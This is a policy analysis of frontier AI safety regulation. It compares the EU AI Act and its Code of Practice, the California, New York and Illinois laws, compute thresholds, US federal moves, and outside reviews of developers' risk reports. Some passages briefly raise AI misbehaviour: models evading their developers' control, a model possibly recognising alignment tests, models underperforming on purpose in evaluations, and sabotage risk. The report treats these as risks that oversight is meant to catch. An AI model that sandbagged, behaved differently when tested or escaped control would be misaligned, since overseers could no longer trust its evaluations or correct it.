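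A company can update its own thresholds in days, and it knows its models better than any legislator does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature that acts early may entrench a bad rule, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report defends California's approach, which lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies the means to check. The disclosures should help legislators write better rules later.

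But this approach encourages vague drafting. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers will prefer promises that are hard to break. A company that promises to restrict any model with at least five takeovers in 181 runs clearly breaks that promise if it releases one with six, but if it promises to restrict models that pose "severe" risk, it can argue for years about what "severe" means.

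Delegating the details to a regulator avoids this, since the people who set the threshold have no product to launch, but it may still be slow. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code suggested reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. At the rate AISI reported, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about 34-fold in two years. A regulator also needs staff who can tell a good test from a bad one, and AI companies are competing for the same people.

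A definition of how much harm counts as a catastrophe goes out of date much more slowly than a test does, so it is better suited to a statute. The American state laws set that amount, but none of them sets the other half of a risk threshold, which is how likely a catastrophe has to be before the risk is unacceptable.

### The EU's compute threshold and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose models by the computation used to train them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, explains that developers must provide technical documentation and a copyright policy for models trained with at least 10^23 operations. At 10^25 operations or more, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The AI Office, part of the European Commission,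 can also place a model trained with less computation in the upper group.

The Act describes these four duties in broad terms, and the Code of Practice offers companies a detailed way of meeting them. The Code's chapter on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, takes a company through the following steps:

1. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one tier that its model has not reached.
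2. It describes the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far.
3. Before release, it compares the model with the tiers. It leaves a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's ability, the model improves later or users get round the safeguards.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company holds back, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

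This covers several gaps in voluntary frameworks. The duty not to proceed applies to development and use as well as release, whereas METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of twelve company frameworks. The estimates in step 2 give companies a reason to prepare safeguards early, and early preparation made Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 manageable.

The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. One signatory could restrict a model that takes over a network in 1 percent of attempts, while another could wait until the rate reached 20 percent, and both tiers would be measurable. Georgetown University's CSET argues that the tiers still matter because a company that has defined them in advance cannot adjust its tolerance just before a release. The Code only partly prevents such adjustments. It requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before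 putting a model on the market, and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. A company that used all the allowed time would leave the Office about a week to read it before the launch. Companies may also revise their frameworks later, provided they explain each change in a changelog.

The Code also has a narrow competitor clause, which exempts a company from the chapter's security rules for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exception is easier to defend than the ones in company policies, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. It also leaves the rules on misuse in place.

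Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the same four duties.

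### What the AI Office can do

Companies had a year to comply with these duties before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can also fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI.

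The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. It had been holding these dialogues since 2025 and expected them to continue or intensify after August. An official likewise told Tech Policy Press that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue".

This is a reasonable way to begin, because the Office can ask for changes to a vague tier without first proving in a formal case that the company broke the law. By early December the powers were only four months old, so the number of fines would be a poor measure of whether the powers work. But the Code treats what companies send to the Office as confidential. If the Office persuades a company to lower a threshold, or accepts one it should have rejected, outsiders may never find out.

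Staffing may limit the Office more than the law does. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the chairs of the safety chapter wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the Office's technical staff but warned that they were few and constantly facing urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following new developments in AI. An office in that position would struggle to check a company's claim that its model falls just short of a tier.

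### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have built on it. All three laws cover "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer based outside these states is still covered if people in them can use its models.

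The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
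- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The condition about oversight leaves a large gap for cyberattacks. In the earlier example, a model gives a skilled team the expertise it lacks to sabotage a power grid, but people carry out every step. That attack would seem to fall outside the definition however much damage it did, because the model did not act without oversight. If the same team used the model to make a nerve agent, the definition would apply. The requirement of $1 billion in damage already excludes nearly all cases of hackers asking a chatbot for help, if that was the legislators' concern.

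A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its weights and its internal use of models. With each model release, it must summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The table shows the main differences between the states. The Illinois column is based on the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the New York column is based on a law firm's analysis, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

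| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent yearly audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
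| Power to write further rules | Narrow | Broad | Narrow |
| Penalty for a first violation | Up to $1 million | $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Penalty for later violations | Up to $1 million each | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million each |

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see the audit as the law's main step beyond the other two (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three laws are deliberately complementary. California requires transparency, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds the audit. A company that operates nationwide faces all three laws, which together are stricter than any one of them.

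Even so, the American fines are small for a large company. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. The American laws therefore rely mostly on embarrassment, on employees who report violations and on the risk that a published breach will help others sue. If a state attorney general found that a company had broken its own safety rules, the finding would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

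These laws also don't stop a company from weakening its thresholds. California's law requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This deadline seems to run from the date of the change, so a company could loosen a threshold, release a model that the old text would have ruled out and publish the change a few weeks later. The company would still have to summarise its risk assessments in the new model's report at launch, which might reveal the change. Legislators could close this gap by requiring publication before a change takes effect, as the constructed clause on network intrusion does.

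### Two documents at each company

Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to cover that law and other legal requirements. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI has the same arrangement with its Frontier Governance Framework and Preparedness Framework.

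The separation has practical advantages. A company can try out an ambitious commitment in its voluntary policy without risking a fine if it proves unworkable. Companies might never have written some of these commitments if every sentence had been legally enforceable. Regulators get a document that follows the legal definitions, including the compute thresholds, which OpenAI's voluntary policy does not use.

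But a developer probably faces no penalty for ignoring a threshold that exists only in its voluntary policy. California can fine a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and a company will argue that this means the document it published to comply with the law. Anthropic's compliance framework lists the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It does not list faster AI research, although Anthropic declared in November that it had met its voluntary threshold for that. The company therefore appears able to change its policy on that threshold without breaking the law.

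OpenAI's documents differ in a similar way. The highest cyber tier in its compliance framework has almost the same wording as the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. Only the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, specifically requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The compliance framework has a general rule that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development, internal use or release when the remaining risk is acceptable. If OpenAI judged the risk acceptable and continued development before specifying those safeguards, it might violate its voluntary commitment but still comply with its legal framework.

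A developer's compliance document can also be stricter than its voluntary policy. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, but the company's compliance framework sorts models into tiers for several risks, including cyberattacks. The law has therefore preserved something that Anthropic dropped from its own policy, and anyone who read only that policy would misunderstand what the company has committed to.

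California's attorney general has two possible ways to hold companies to their voluntary policies. SB 53 bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that claimed to have followed its voluntary policy when it knew it hadn't could therefore be violating the law. The attorney general could also argue that a voluntary safety policy counts as a framework under SB 53, whatever the company calls it, because the statute defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI's statement that its two documents "together" describe its practices supports this reading. A court may or may not accept the argument, but the legislature could settle the matter by requiring each company to list every published threshold in the enforceable document.

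Anthropic had hoped that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its own general commitment to pause with conditional promises. This doesn't contradict its earlier hope, because it made the change openly, but it does show that the law does little to stop a company from weakening its commitments if the company is willing to take the criticism.

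### The veto of SB 1047

California had tried a stronger law first. In 2024 the legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them. Developers would have needed to be able to shut down a model and its copies completely. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. CSIS reports that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have considered the bill too burdensome at the time.

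Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended greater transparency. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the later bill, SB 53, as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

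Newsom's objection was fair, but SB 53 did not address it. The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and replaced the model's cost with the company's revenue, so it does not cover small specialised models either. It differed in requiring less of the companies it covered. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that resembled existing industry practice passed. New York removed mandatory outside audits from its bill, and California added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before it became law.

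Illinois is a counterexample because its audit requirement survived, about a year after the other two states had given up on theirs. Legislators may find it easier to add one new duty to a scheme that companies already follow than to pass the whole scheme at once. If so, the veto delayed some of the stronger rules rather than ending them, though no state has revived the shutdown requirement.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

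A compute threshold can miss dangerous models, which worried Newsom, or cover too many ordinary ones, which worried the chairs of the EU's safety chapter. The chairs had drafted the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Crowell & Moring report a similar forecast for the American threshold, with about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

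Better training methods cause the opposite problem. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If training a model with that ability takes just over 10^26 operations today, training an equally capable one next year would take about 3.3 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. In a little over two years, it would take less than 10^25, which is below the EU's threshold too. The ability would be just as dangerous, and many more companies could afford to train a model that has it.

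California counts the computation a developer uses for the original training run and for later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not count the computation customers use when they run the model. That additional computation can make a model considerably more dangerous without adding to its legal total. In cyberattack tests, for example, models got further on AISI's simulated network when they had more tokens to work with.

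Outsiders also have trouble checking the figure, because they have to estimate computation that the developer can easily count from whatever the developer discloses. CSIS reported that in May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice cover only those two developers. Yet Anthropic, which had no model on the list, had already published a framework to comply with SB 53.

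Legislators have tried several repairs:

- The EU lets the AI Office designate a model below the threshold. Its chairs also wanted a fast way for companies to show that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, and suggested exploring thresholds based on capability.
- California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions each year from January 2027. The department can only make recommendations, so any change needs a new law.
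- An earlier version of New York's bill covered models that a developer had trained on a larger model's outputs, if the computation cost at least $5 million. This was probably a reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap R1 model. The legislature later removed the provision, which would have missed small models built in any other way.

The EU's power of designation is the best of these because it lets a regulator act on evidence about a particular model. A compute threshold still works as the first filter that Koessler and colleagues proposed, but it is a bad way to decide who can ignore a dangerous result. If a small model takes over a simulated network, that result is direct evidence of a dangerous capability, while compute is only a proxy for it.

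### No finished standard to copy

Legislators who wanted a capability threshold in law have also lacked a text to copy. When California and the EU were drafting their rules, the researchers who had called for red lines could offer principles and examples, but no agreed test with an agreed pass mark.

The closest thing to a ready-made text is a safety framework template that METR (2025) released into the public domain in August 2025. It contains sample wording but also placeholder sections for companies to fill in, and METR cautions that it doesn't necessarily represent an ideal framework. METR based the template mainly on the EU's Code, which had come out a month earlier, so in this case the researchers drew on the regulators' text.

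Because there is no standard, the Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods. This keeps the text from going out of date, but the company and the AI Office then have to agree on what counts as state of the art. A company could defend a weak test by showing that its rivals use the same one. California similarly asks companies how they incorporate national and international standards, which has little effect until someone writes those standards.

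*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This describes the American state laws well, since they punish a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a poor one. It is too strong for Europe, where the Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks and the Commission can order them to do more. But until there is an agreed measure of what is adequate, the Commission will have to argue each case on its own facts.

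Researchers could help most by publishing complete tests that specify the number of runs, the token budget and the result that counts as crossing the threshold. Regulators can adjust a number they disagree with far more easily than they can design a whole test.

### Federal action in 2026

The US government spent much of 2025 and early 2026 trying to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state laws in court, and DWT considers the New York and California laws possible prime targets. The administration's position softened after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself on a large scale. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release. The executive order it issued at the start of June set up only a voluntary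 scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models.

The government then went much further without a new law. On 12 June, it used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government also asked OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

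These were the strongest restrictions that any American authority had placed on the release of a model, and they were not based on a capability threshold set by Congress. An executive can act quickly this way, which may be necessary in an emergency. But companies can't prepare for an unwritten limit, and the public can't tell whether the government would treat a rival's equally capable model the same way or what would persuade it to lift the restrictions.

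Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act in the same week as the executive order. They presented it as a starting point for discussion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for advanced models closely follow the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft relies on transparency and audits, and gives a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models.

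The dispute over the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is mostly about which powers it would take from the states. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, including the conditions for releasing them. States could still enforce general laws on matters such as deceptive practices and product liability. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thinks its ban on state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

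Bullock's judgement seems right for thresholds in particular. The federal draft resembles what the three states already require, so the country would gain consistency and a better-informed regulator but lose the states' ability to try something stronger, as Illinois has done. A federal minimum that let states add stricter thresholds would avoid this loss, though companies would have to follow several sets of rules.

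OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June, the day after the executive order. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's first proposal as "reverse federalism", meaning that it would turn recent and pending state laws into a national one. Anthropic had also been calling for a federal transparency law, with flexible standards that would apply only to the largest developers. Companies benefit from one set of rules instead of many, and they already comply with most of what these proposals contain. Their support is therefore good evidence that the rules are workable, but it does little to show that they are strict enough.

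### The running example under each kind of law

Suppose a company's model takes over a simulated network in 9 of 181 runs. Under the illustrative rule, which no government has adopted, only vetted customers may use a model with five or more takeovers. The company releases the model to everyone anyway. The table shows who could respond if the rule were in the company's legal framework or in a statute.

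| Kind of law | Where the threshold would be | Who could enforce it | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The company's risk tiers | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Recall of the model and a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover |
| California | The company's framework | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | The company's framework, plus any rules the state adds | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then up to $3 million |
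| Illinois, from 2028 | The company's framework, with a yearly audit | Attorney General | $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| A statute with a fixed threshold | The statute | Whoever the statute names | A court order against release, if the statute allows one |

In California, the case would depend on the wording of the company's framework. If the company promised restrictions at five takeovers in 181 runs, it broke that promise. If it promised them at "a success rate of 5 percent", it could point out that 9 out of 181 is 4.97 percent. The attorney general would have to answer that the true rate could easily be higher, and a court might not want to punish a company on the basis of a confidence interval. Even if the state won, SB 53 provides only for a fine, so the model would stay on the market unless the company chose to withdraw it.

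The company could also have left the rule out. California requires thresholds for catastrophic risks, which involve more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. At $4 million per takeover, an incident would need more than 250 takeovers to qualify. A single campaign that used the same flaw against hundreds of companies might qualify, but separate gangs that did the same total damage over a year would not, even though the illustrative threshold was meant to limit that harm. OpenAI's compliance framework shows how a company might set a different threshold. Its middle cyber tier refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, and a simulated network without defenders probably doesn't count as one.

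New York's regulator might be able to fill such a gap, because it can write rules to implement the act. It could try to require every large developer to report results from a standard intrusion test. It is less clear whether the regulator could also set the pass mark, because the act tells companies to define their own thresholds. In Illinois, an auditor could discover the nine takeovers even if the company had not published them, but would compare them with the company's own promises.

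The EU's Code suits the example best. A tier defined by takeovers is measurable, and the required safety margin addresses the argument about 4.97 percent. Nine takeovers in 181 runs are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as 8.5 percent, so a company that ignored this uncertainty would struggle to show that it had left any margin. The Commission could ask for the test logs, run the test itself and require safeguards or a recall. It could also act against a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which none of the American state laws would cover.

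A fixed threshold in a statute would leave the least room for argument about whether the company broke the law. But it would also keep the same 181 runs, token budget and simulated networks until the legislature voted again, by which time a model might need a different test. A legislature could avoid this by writing the $1 billion limit and the power to stop a release into the statute, and requiring a regulator to set the test and update it at least twice a year. In the United States, CAISI would be the natural choice because it already tests models before release, but it does so only under voluntary agreements and would need Congress to give it that authority.

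## Independent checks on whether developers keep their commitments

A fine for breaking a safety framework deters nobody unless someone outside the company can find out that the company broke it. Under most frameworks, the same company writes the threshold, runs the test, makes the determination and judges its own safeguards. To check all of this, an outsider needs:

- the test and its settings, including the tools, the token budget, the number of runs and the cut-off the company chose beforehand
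- the model itself, before release and with its safeguards removed, to see whether a second tester gets the same result
- records of how the safeguards performed, including any periods when they were off
- the reasoning that led from the evidence to the decision, including any disagreement among staff.

The safeguard records are probably the hardest to get. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters were missing for about 11 months, which comes to roughly 400,000 exchanges a day. Customers could not have noticed, and the public learned of the gap only because Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report, which also downgraded the company's February verdict. Anthropic's policy requires such reports to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one. Contractors are easier to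 trace than anonymous customers, so the danger was probably smaller than the number of exchanges suggests.

### Grading the frameworks

Anyone can check the text of a framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. The last column of the table shows the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve frameworks for each criterion.

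| Dimension | Median | Highest score | Copying every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8 percent. SaferAI chose a demanding standard, so the low scores are less damning than they look. But a company can't easily dismiss the last column as unrealistic, because at least one company has already put each of those practices in writing.

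Risk analysis was the weakest dimension. No company defined the risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity, and none set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Within risk treatment, the median score for measures against loss of control was only 6 percent. All twelve companies also scored zero for promising not to interfere with external evaluators' findings.

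The main objection to these grades, as SaferAI acknowledges, is that they measure documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a sparse framework scores badly and one that ignores its promises can score well. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a system card. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high.

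Other graders reach different rankings. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both gave Google DeepMind 20 percent, but SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent. SaferAI ranked G42 third and discloses that it helped write that company's framework. SaferAI's grade for Anthropic predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

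The grades are still useful for the narrower purpose of judging how much an audit could cover. An auditor can only check a company's conduct against its promises, so even an honest audit of a low-scoring company would have little to test.

### What model reports leave out

Model reports, also called system cards, contain more evidence of developers' conduct. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how these reports should describe chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts and arrived at 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other. Under the standard, a company should explain which results would rule an ability in or out, how testers tried to elicit it, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a full account of a bad test could still score well.

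*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. For example, no company fully described its elicitation or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

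Gupta and colleagues later wrote that "no single model report" met the criteria, which makes the finding sound broader than it is. The study covered only three reports, all from spring 2025, before the standard existed. These were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' reports were probably worse, but newer ones may be better. All three graders had helped write the standard, though they invited the companies to dispute their assessments.

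These omissions can hide a change in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology, which suggests no progress. It had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. In the format that the test's makers later recommended, where the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation, which had not yet been published, but anyone relying on its report would have missed the gain.

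Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its other models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The experts' scores change how a reader would interpret the results, because a Gemini score well below them would have been a reason to rule the ability out.

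### Testing before release

A second tester with access to the model can catch problems that no report would reveal. The UK's AISI and the American CAISI both test models for developers, and AISI's account of Claude Mythos Preview gave the number of attempts and the token budget that outsiders need. As government institutes, they also don't depend on developers' fees. But developers mostly cooperate voluntarily, and neither institute can block a release over a bad result. Reed and colleagues also note that testing before release sometimes happens under significant time pressure.

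Developers also hire outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside groups run their own tests, review OpenAI's methods, or have specialists try the model on tasks from their field and judge how much it would help a novice. For GPT-5, groups testing biological and cyber risks got versions with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read the model's reasoning, which can reveal when it underperforms on purpose.

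When a test is too expensive for outsiders to repeat, it makes sense for them to review its methods. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate the worst that a malicious user could make them do. Outside reviewers recommended improvements to the procedure, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. The reviewers therefore improved the evidence behind the release decision, though OpenAI doesn't claim that they changed the decision.

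OpenAI's contracts limit what evaluators can publish. The excerpts it has released require evaluators to get written approval before publishing their research, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. But under those terms, an evaluator who found that an unreleased model had crossed a threshold would need OpenAI's permission to tell the public.

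### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model over the AI research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The company's officers, board or Trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. Williams and Freund wrote that, without broader review, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report, and would want it to ask for one next time at the latest.

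Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum by inviting METR to review several reports, starting with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR thought some of the supporting claims were weak, partly because the model might have recognised the alignment tests. It said it was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

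The May review was harsher, concluding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). The staff survey behind the claim was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report alone, and agreed only because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests.

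Neither review could have affected the release, because Opus 4.6 was already on the market. Both also relied on evidence from after the release. If Anthropic had needed METR's approval before the release, its argument about automated research might well have failed. By the time the May review came out, Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. METR did influence the reports, since it expected Anthropic to revise both.

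The reviews of the August report were also slow, coming out 97 and 113 days after 15 July, the last day the report was meant to cover. If AI progress had doubled in speed, 113 days would bring as much progress as more than seven months did before. For a compulsory review, Anthropic's policy calls for public comments within 30 days, but reviewers may receive the report after the chief executive has approved it. The company says it is working toward finishing reviews before the board and the Trust examine the report.

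#### Did a review change a decision?

The closest case is the AI research threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company wrote that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed "plausible". Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below 2, and it considered that estimate more likely too high than too low. The public sentence was therefore defensible, but it left out important uncertainty. METR could point this out only because it had read both versions.

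METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further than a review of the report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range doesn't settle whether the company had passed a threshold of 2, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the assessment as showing that it probably had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

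That same week, Anthropic had written in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. The timing makes it plausible that METR's work affected the determination, though Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion without it. No published review is known to have stopped or delayed a model's release.

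### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private, since training details could help rivals and details of weapons tests could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the model report. The statement's value depends on what the developer lets the body see and publish.

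| Arrangement | What evaluators saw | Company's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Early models, some without safeguards | Written approval | OpenAI approved several reports |
| METR's review for Anthropic, 20 October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Veto and redaction | Anthropic used neither |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

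In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. It needed no redactions, whereas the much deeper November assessment lost most of its best evidence to redaction. Deeper access probably gives reviewers a better basis for their conclusions, but readers then have to take more of those conclusions on trust.

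An important protection in the newer terms let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. A second reviewer with the same evidence would reassure readers more, but Anthropic's policy allows the company to split a report among reviewers by subject, so a compulsory review might give each section only one outside reader.

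Security is easier to manage when evaluators work inside the company, because sensitive files don't have to leave its systems. Six METR staff received almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company computers and workspace, according to a report on a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions.

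### Who evaluates, and who pays

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that wider review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them. By October, the supply of evaluators looked a little better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture alongside METR, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face and others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had also shown that one evaluator could assess several rivals at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in that pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies.

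Still, these checks rely heavily on METR, which introduced the idea of safety frameworks, wrote a template for them, contributed staff to the reporting standard and now reviews companies' risk reports. If METR overlooks a type of problem, several of the checks may miss it too.

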